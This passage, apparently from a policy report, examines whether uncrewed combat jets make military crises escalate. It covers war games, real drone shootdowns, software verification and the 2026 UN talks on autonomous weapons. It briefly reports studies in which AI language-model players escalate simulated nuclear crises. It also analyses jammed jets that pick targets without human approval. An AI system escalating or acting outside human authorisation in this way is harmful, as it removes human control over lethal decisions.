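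Another game, by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution, examined how to avoid collisions between American and Chinese uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safer operating rules even if China refused to do the same, or agreed and then broke the rules. This conclusion is expert advice and does not measure how much such rules would help.

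Some researchers now replace human players with AI language models. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups' responses agreed considerably but differed in significant ways. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. They argue that nobody yet knows what causes AI to escalate. A language model that advises a government is also very different from the software that flies a fighter, so these games give little guidance on how a CCA would behave.

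### Five real cases

Real governments face consequences that war-game players do not. The table compares cases in which an aircraft was lost during a confrontation or a neighbouring war spilled over a border.

| Incident | What was lost | Who decided | How fast | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese J-8 fighter and US EP-3 collide, April 2001 | The J-8 and its pilot; the damaged EP-3 landed in China with 24 people aboard | The two pilots, then both governments | Seconds for the collision, 11 days for the talks | China released the crew after a US letter of regret |
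| Turkey shoots down a Russian drone and then a jet, October and November 2015 | The drone; later the jet, one of its two crew and a rescuer | Turkish forces, then Russia's leaders | Minutes of warnings before Turkey fired on the jet | No visible response to the drone; Russian air strikes after the jet |
| Iran shoots down a US RQ-4, June 2019 | A drone worth about $130 million | Iranian forces, then President Trump | Trump cancelled a strike within a day | US cyberattack |
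| Russian Su-27 and US MQ-9 collide, March 2023 | The drone | Russian pilots, then the drone's remote crew | Over half an hour of close passes | US protest and a call between defence ministers |
| Russian drones enter Poland, September 2025 | Several drones | NATO commanders and pilots | One night | NATO consultations and extra air patrols |

### The EP-3 and the MQ-9

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, flew very close to an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres off the island of Hainan. The two aircraft collided, and Wang died. The EP-3 fell thousands of feet before its pilot regained control and landed at a Chinese airfield without permission. China held the crew for 11 days and released them after the United States wrote that it was "very sorry" for Wang's death and for the landing. China returned the aircraft in pieces in July.

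If the EP-3 had been uncrewed, China would have had no American crew to hold, and the talks would probably have been easier, but Wang would still have died. An incident with an uncrewed aircraft may therefore still leave the other side with a death to respond to.

The MQ-9 incident began in a similar way, when two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted the American drone over the Black Sea on 14 March 2023. According to the United States, the fighters dumped fuel on the drone and flew in front of it until one struck its propeller. The drone's remote crew then brought it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and blamed the crash on the drone's own manoeuvres.

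The American and Russian defence ministers spoke the next day. The United States published video from the drone a day later and continued to fly in the area, but did not attack Russian forces. This restraint was easier because no Americans had been killed, injured or captured. The United States was also trying to stay out of direct combat with Russia over Ukraine, and no Russian pilot had died, which may also explain the restraint.

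The drone's data link let a person choose to bring the damaged aircraft down in the sea, and it transmitted the video that supported the American account. Neither would have been possible if the link had been jammed. Leys's scenario, in which two governments blame each other after the records of a fight are lost, is much more plausible without such video.

### Iran and the cancelled strike

Early on 20 June 2019, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large unarmed surveillance drone, near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, which the United States denied. President Trump prepared to strike three Iranian sites that night. By his own account, he cancelled the attack ten minutes beforehand, after a general estimated that it would kill 150 people.

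"We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". The World's *Ladder theory* (2022) concludes that the incident stayed limited because the aircraft was a drone. Trump's explanation supports that view, but it also shows that the loss of a drone nearly led to a strike, and that the likely Iranian deaths, as well as the absence of American ones, influenced the decision not to strike.

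The United States instead launched a cyberattack, as Lin-Greenberg notes. This was still retaliation, but it was less violent and easier for Iran to ignore. An RQ-4 cost about 30 times as much as the Predator in Lin-Greenberg's game, which suggests that restraint does not depend on the lost drone being cheap.

Trump also had most of a day to hear casualty estimates and change his mind, and his order to stop could still reach the forces carrying out the attack. An uncrewed fighter whose lost-link rules allowed it to return fire would have done so within seconds, before anyone could consider how many people would die.

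An Iranian commander later said that an American P-8 patrol aircraft with about 35 people aboard had been flying nearby and Iran had chosen not to shoot at it. Trump thanked Iran for that choice. If the commander was telling the truth, Iran treated the drone as a safer target. The drone's lack of a crew reduced the American response but may also have made the attack more likely.

### Turkey, Russia and a rescue

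Turkey's shootdowns of a Russian drone and a Russian Su-24 jet in 2015 make a closer comparison than the American cases, because they involved the same two countries about a month apart. Russia publicly ignored the loss of the drone. After losing the jet, it bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria, according to Lin-Greenberg.

The second incident also shows how a rescue can add to the losses. Rebels in Syria shot one of the two Russian airmen as the two parachuted down. A Russian marine died when a helicopter searching for survivors came under fire.

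The two incidents are still not a controlled experiment. A bomber has more military value than a small drone, and Turkey's second attack may have looked more serious because it followed the first. Russia could also deny owning the drone, which would have been much harder if an airman had appeared on camera.

The death of a crew raises the pressure on a government to respond, but does not always lead to a strike. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people. Lin-Greenberg describes a large American military mobilisation in response. President Nixon did not, however, attack North Korea.

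### Recent drone incursions

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some of them down, the first time NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory during the war. Nobody died. Poland requested consultations with its allies under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and NATO increased its air patrols in the east.

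Governments disagreed about whether Russia had meant to send the drones. Belarus said that jamming had knocked drones off course. Trump said it could have been a mistake, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. As Leys expected, the doubt gave those who wanted a mild response a reason for one, but that reason would have been weaker if a drone had hit a block of flats.

In February 2026 an American F-35 shot down an Iranian drone that was flying towards the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln in the Arabian Sea. American and Iranian officials still held talks in Oman a few days later. The two countries were at war by the end of the month, but their dispute was about far more than one drone. The case suggests that losing a drone need not end diplomacy, and that a calm response to the loss is weak evidence that peace will last.

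### Milder responses and more shootdowns

Most of these games and incidents suggest that governments respond less forcefully to the loss of a machine. But Leys argued that governments may also send such machines more often, and that rivals may shoot at them more readily.

Lin-Greenberg cites research showing that American presidents, national security officials and the public are more willing to deploy drones than crewed aircraft. *Armed UAV in conflict escalation and inter state crisis* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, warns that armed drones may make force seem less risky to the government using it. Lin-Greenberg also reports that players in another of the games were more likely to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected no retaliation.

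An illustration shows how these effects could cancel out. Suppose a country flies 100 crewed patrols in a crisis, each with a 1% chance of being shot down, and a shootdown leads to a strike 60% of the time. The expected number of strikes is:

100 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.6

Now suppose it flies 300 uncrewed patrols, the chance of losing each one is 2%, and a loss leads to a strike only 10% of the time:

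300 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.6

Retaliation is now one-sixth as likely after each loss, but there are six times as many losses. Nobody has measured extra patrols, shootdowns and the likelihood of retaliation for the same crisis. The experiments give the best evidence on retaliation, while the evidence on the other two is more scattered.

The last number may also rise as losses accumulate. Lin-Greenberg argues that repeated attacks could provoke a stronger response once they weaken a country's ability to operate, and that this would happen sooner with a small fleet. Ten lost CCAs would be about 7% of a US Air Force fleet of 150 but 1% of a fleet of 1,000. The allies in RAND's game also tolerated attacks on machines for a while before they sank the submarine.

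American officials said that the Houthi movement in Yemen shot down seven American MQ-9 drones in about six weeks in spring 2025. The case shows that a government will keep sending drones into airspace where it regularly loses them. Whether those losses would have started a fight cannot be determined from this case, because the United States was already bombing the Houthis.

According to Space Daily, Lin-Greenberg writes in a book on the subject that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government that once had to choose between protesting and killing a pilot can now shoot down a drone. This reduces the danger if it replaces an attack on people, but increases it if it replaces a protest, because each side may misjudge how many such attacks the other will accept.

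### When the drone does the shooting

Lin-Greenberg's experiments and the RQ-4 and MQ-9 incidents all concern how a government reacts when it loses an aircraft. A person remotely flew or supervised each of the real American drones, and none of them attacked anyone. The experiments and incidents therefore provide little evidence about what would happen if a CCA fired a missile at a crewed jet.

If it killed the pilot, the other government would be in the position of the teams that had lost the MC-12, with a death to mourn and perhaps remains to recover. The attacking aircraft's lack of a pilot would give that government no reason for restraint. It might even have fewer ways to respond in kind, since shooting down another CCA would not seem equal to a death.

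That government would also want to know whether anyone had ordered the attack. If the aircraft had lost its link and chosen the target itself, some leaders might treat the death as an accident, while others might hold the attacker fully responsible for allowing software to make that choice. The dispute over the drones in Poland suggests that allies could disagree about this even if they had seen the same evidence.

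Lin-Greenberg's method could test this at little cost. Every team would face the same event, the loss of a crewed jet to an uncrewed aircraft. Some teams would learn that a person had approved the shot, some that the aircraft had been jammed and had chosen the target under its lost-link rules, and some that the other government blamed a malfunction but would not share its records. In a second version, people could also play the other side, so that each team had to deal with the response to its plan.

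## Arms control proposals and negotiations

Rivals could agree in advance to share aircraft records. If one side's uncrewed jet then killed a pilot and its government blamed a malfunction, other governments would find that explanation easier to believe. Rivals could also agree to limit the aircraft themselves. Arms control has worked best for things that inspectors can count, such as missiles and tanks. Whether a fighter needs human approval before it fires depends on its software, which is much harder to check.

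### What inspectors can't see

Two CCAs of the same type could have identical sensors, missiles and radios even if one holds fire when jammed and the other looks for new targets. An inspector would have to examine the software to tell them apart, and the finding would hold only until the next update. A fleet's software could change within hours of an inspection. Engineers sometimes changed the X-62A's software while the jet was waiting to take off.

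Air forces also have good reason to keep inspectors from seeing the code, because anyone who learns what makes a jet hold fire can use that knowledge against it.

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed using sealed records to check human control after weapons are fired. A CCA could store the target data, the operator's approval, the time and the software version for each shot. A program would turn this record into a hash, a short string of characters that changes completely if a single digit of the record is altered. The owner would give the hash to an international body and keep the record secret. If another country later complained about a shot, the owner would hand over only that record, and inspectors would recompute the hash. A match would show that nobody had altered the record since the owner deposited the hash.

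A match would not show that the record was true to begin with, or that the owner had deposited a hash for every shot. Counting missiles could help reveal missing hashes. If inspectors find 40 missiles at a base in January and 31 in June but have received only six hashes, the owner has three missiles to account for.

Jamming weakens the scheme in the cases that matter most. A jammed jet cannot send its hash until it regains contact or lands, which gives the owner time to write a false record, and a jet that crashes in enemy territory may never send one. A record also cannot show how carefully someone considered a request. An approval sent within a fifth of a second would look automatic, but a pilot could approve every request without thought and appear careful by waiting ten seconds each time.

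A demonstration would test the aircraft more directly. The host would cut the link in flight, present a target that nobody had approved and let foreign observers see whether the jet held fire. If it did, the observers would know that the jet can hold fire, but not that it will run the same software in a war. They would also learn how it reacts to jamming. An air force that has already announced that its jets return home when jammed has less to lose by revealing this, and would benefit if rivals believed the announcement.

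### Limits on numbers, bases and weapons

Governments could avoid the problem of verifying software by limiting what satellites and inspectors can observe. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe capped NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact at 6,800 combat aircraft each and allowed inspections at bases. A cap on uncrewed fighters would leave each air force free to choose its own lost-link rules, but it would limit how many jets could go wrong at once and slow a race in fleet size. The United States has barely begun to build its planned fleet, so it has little reason to accept a low cap now.

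Limits on basing would increase the time aircraft need to reach a border. A jet based 500 kilometres away needs almost 28 minutes at 300 metres a second. But confining CCAs to a few distant airfields would make them easier to destroy in a first strike, so the limits could reduce stability overall.

An agreement could allow uncrewed jets to carry air-to-air missiles but ban missiles for attacking ground radars, some of which may serve nuclear forces. Observers could see a missile under a Fury's wing, but inspectors would have to look inside a Vengeance's weapons bay.

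### A ban on weapons without human control

Many campaigners want a treaty to prohibit weapons that lack meaningful human control. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) calls for an explicit ban on weapons that "inherently lack" such control.

Such a ban would allow a CCA that holds fire when jammed and would probably prohibit a jet with no data link that picks its own targets. The hard case is a CCA that waits for approval while its link works but looks for new targets when the link fails. A person controls it until an enemy starts jamming, so it doesn't inherently lack human control. To prohibit this design, the treaty would have to classify an aircraft by what it does in the worst conditions its designers could foresee.

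The treaty would also have to specify when a person must exercise control. If it let a commander do so before take-off, by choosing an area and a type of enemy aircraft, even a CCA that searches for and attacks targets while jammed might be legal.

### Prohibitions for some weapons, rules for others

Under the two-tier approach, states would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 member states that decide by consensus. Its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements of an instrument".

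The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) prohibits using an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures to achieve it. Some of these measures would work better than others on a jammed fighter.

| Measure in the December 2025 draft | What happens when the link fails |
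|---|---|
| Limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | The limits still work if the jet can identify targets and knows its own position |
| Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention | A switch to hunting that a person programmed beforehand may still be allowed |
| Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it can deactivate itself | Remote deactivation fails, but an onboard timer would work |

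The "and/or" wording allows a state to satisfy the last measure with only a remote off switch, which is useless under jamming. The draft has no clause on lost communications. A single sentence like the Pentagon's 2012 rule, which limited a jammed weapon to targets an operator had already selected, would have fixed this.

### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, had stopped the clock so that the session could officially end on 4 September.

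According to a machine transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch told delegates before they adopted the definition of an autonomous weapon that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A CCA with an autonomous mode would therefore fall under the definition even if its pilots never used that mode. The definition covers a weapon that picks its own targets from a category, but not attacks on a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation.

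This line is almost the same as the Pentagon's, so a jammed CCA that finishes an attack on jets its pilot selected would not be acting as an autonomous weapon. It is less clear how the definition treats a jet that has no autonomous mode today but could receive one in an update.

The chair's July draft had included stronger safeguards, such as required assurances that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission parameters, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that states removed references to predictability, reliability, ethical considerations, design and development from the final version. Removing the references to design matters for aircraft that lose their communications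 link, because engineers write the lost-link rules long before a commander uses the aircraft. The final text still affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement.

The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats had pushed for the cuts on the last day, behind closed doors with the UN's cameras off. Tan (2026), writing for China's Xinhua news agency, reported that each country brought about ten lawyers and that smaller delegations struggled to keep up. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the two countries also secured the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. That requirement would have affected a jammed fighter more than any other deleted passage, because no one can review a new target while the link is down. None of these accounts mentions a clause on lost communications,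 either kept or deleted.

Before the group adopted the report, Turkey, which builds the Kizilelma, stated for the record that the text does not require constant, direct human control. It said that a weapon may act autonomously, including to protect itself, within parameters a person has already authorised. Under this interpretation, a jammed Kizilelma could fire back at an attacker if someone had authorised it to do so before take-off.

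### The Red Cross and weapons aimed at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that such weapons could hardly avoid a serious risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ban would cover any weapon that a person's presence triggers, or whose target profile represents a person.

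The ICRC's proposal would let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military "by nature", and its examples include tanks and warships, which carry people. It would therefore allow a jammed CCA to attack a crewed fighter. The target profile in the CCA's software would describe an aircraft, even though a person is inside. The proposal would not allow the CCA to attack a pilot who had ejected, which existing law already forbids.

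The ICRC's restriction of autonomous attacks to objects that are always military would also protect chartered airliners that no longer carry troops. The working paper gives the similar example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary use before the strike. A commander may have good reason to regard an airliner carrying troops as a target when an autonomous jet takes off, but if the jet is then jammed, the commander cannot update it when the soldiers get off. The restriction avoids this problem only if the software can distinguish an airliner from a bomber.

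### Voluntary norms

Governments can also make political commitments, which are quicker to agree on than treaties and carry no legal penalty if broken. A declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 calls for safeguards such as the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A jammed aircraft could provide this safeguard only through its own onboard rules, and the declaration leaves each state to decide what those rules are.

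Support for voluntary norms has also weakened. More than 60 countries endorsed a blueprint at a 2024 Seoul summit on responsible military AI, but only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit signed its agreement, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

### Would a treaty stop air combat?

Most of the proposals would limit combat between military aircraft rather than ban it.

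| Proposal | Jammed CCA finishes an approved attack | Jammed CCA chooses a new enemy fighter |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on weapons without meaningful human control | Probably allowed if the approval is recent | Banned, unless choosing an area in advance counts as control |
| Two-tier approach, as in the experts' text | Allowed | Allowed within limits if its effects are predictable enough |
| ICRC position | Allowed | Allowed within limits |
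| Voluntary norms | Allowed | Left to each state |

Humanitarian law exists mainly to protect civilians and people who can no longer fight, and a dogfight over open sea endangers few of them. A treaty could therefore protect civilians well without preventing two formations of jammed jets from shooting at each other during a crisis and starting a war by accident. To prevent this, states would need either a specific rule for aircraft that lose their control links or an agreement about how aircraft behave near each other.

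### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed.

| When | Proposed task |
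|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
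| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" replaces "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions disappear |

The conference told the expert group to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. States will decide afterwards whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, according to the legal news service Jurist. Any state can still block a binding result.

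Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", but Løvold considers it a setback. Earlier mandates give some support to both views. In 2021 members had already asked the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they want the instrument itself. The group's task has grown, but after five years states have still not committed to binding rules.

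### Why governments disagreed

At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia repeated its view that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons. It added that such weapons could reduce the harm in war, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November, Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing negotiations of any kind.

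The United States preferred voluntary norms. In March 2026 it rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. American delegates argued that existing law does not require a fixed standard, and that such a standard could restrict legitimate military capabilities. But under the American wording, a commander could show good faith and care before take-off and then have no control over a jammed fighter two hours later.

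Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. Austria, one of seven states that led the push for a protocol, warned in September that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law. The gap between the Pentagon's rules and China's very narrow definition of an autonomous weapon supports this warning. Austria also said another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes.

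Counts of the treaty's supporters vary. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members. During the November conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 that supported or were open to a binding instrument. China welcomed the experts' report and called for a next step that all sides could accept.

These numbers matter less than they seem to because decisions require consensus, which lets individual great powers block them, as Creutz (2026) points out in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. The resolution arranged consultations in New York, but such resolutions don't bind states.

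Supporters of a ban could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as happened with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty and would probably stay out of this one too. It could still affect them through their allies. Belgium, a NATO member, was among the seven states that led the push for a protocol. If it signed the treaty, it might refuse to host American jets with an autonomous mode.

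### An incidents agreement for uncrewed jets

Rivals can sometimes agree on how to behave near each other even when they can't agree on what weapons may do. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972, after their ships and aircraft had harassed one another for years. It banned simulated attacks and required aircraft commanders to approach the other side with "the greatest caution and prudence". The two navies met every year to review incidents. The agreement was easier to sign because it didn't limit ships or weapons.

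The same approach suits uncrewed jets because radar can show whether an aircraft came too close, and nobody has to inspect its software. But "caution and prudence" are instructions for a human pilot. A jammed jet would need specific numbers, such as a minimum distance from foreign military aircraft:

minimum distance = closing speed × (time to register a lost link + time to turn away)

If two jets close at 600 metres a second, and the uncrewed one needs 10 seconds to detect a lost link and 10 more to turn away, the minimum separation is 12 kilometres. That is more than three times the distance at which a pilot would normally notice another aircraft by eye. A rule requiring this separation would prevent the close intercepts that air forces use to identify unknown aircraft, so states might apply it only to uncrewed jets that carry weapons. A country could also exploit the rule by flying towards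 a rival's patrols to drive them away.

An agreement could also cover jamming. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to avoid peacetime interference with each other's command networks if it could harm people or damage equipment. A similar promise about the data links of uncrewed jets would reduce the temptation to jam first in a crisis. A coastal state would probably want something in return, since it would be giving up its least violent way of sending the jets home. The other side could agree to keep its armed uncrewed jets a set distance from the coast.

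Marking uncrewed jets, for instance with a distinctive light or transponder code, would let foreign pilots know that no one is aboard and could keep them from expecting human reactions. It might also make the jets more tempting targets. Iran said it had spared a crewed American aircraft and shot down a drone instead. Stealthy jets would stop transmitting the signal in a war, so marking would be most useful on peacetime patrols.

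A hotline is too slow to stop a fight that lasts seconds, but it could help before either side sends more aircraft. Officers could agree in advance what information to exchange after an incident, such as whether the link had failed, whether a person had approved the shot, and any surviving video. A hotline also requires the other side to answer, and China declined an American request for a call between defence chiefs after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In the longer term, experts quoted in heise online's *Artificial Intelligence* hope for a shared database of incidents involving military AI.

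An air force can adopt some of these measures without a rival's agreement. For example, it can program its own jets to keep their distance, as the experts in the war game on avoiding collisions recommended.

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to fly large fleets of uncrewed fighters near each other, have begun to discuss AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If the channel covers military aircraft, it could serve as the hotline described above.

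Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further and said that the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. In November 2024, by contrast, both governments stated in writing that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

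Even if Bessent's account is accurate, "involved" could require very little human control over a jammed fighter. A commander who sends out a jet with permission to hunt for targets is involved in the decision, and so is a pilot who approves each shot. A written agreement would have to specify which kind of involvement the two governments mean, and whether the requirement still applies when the link fails.
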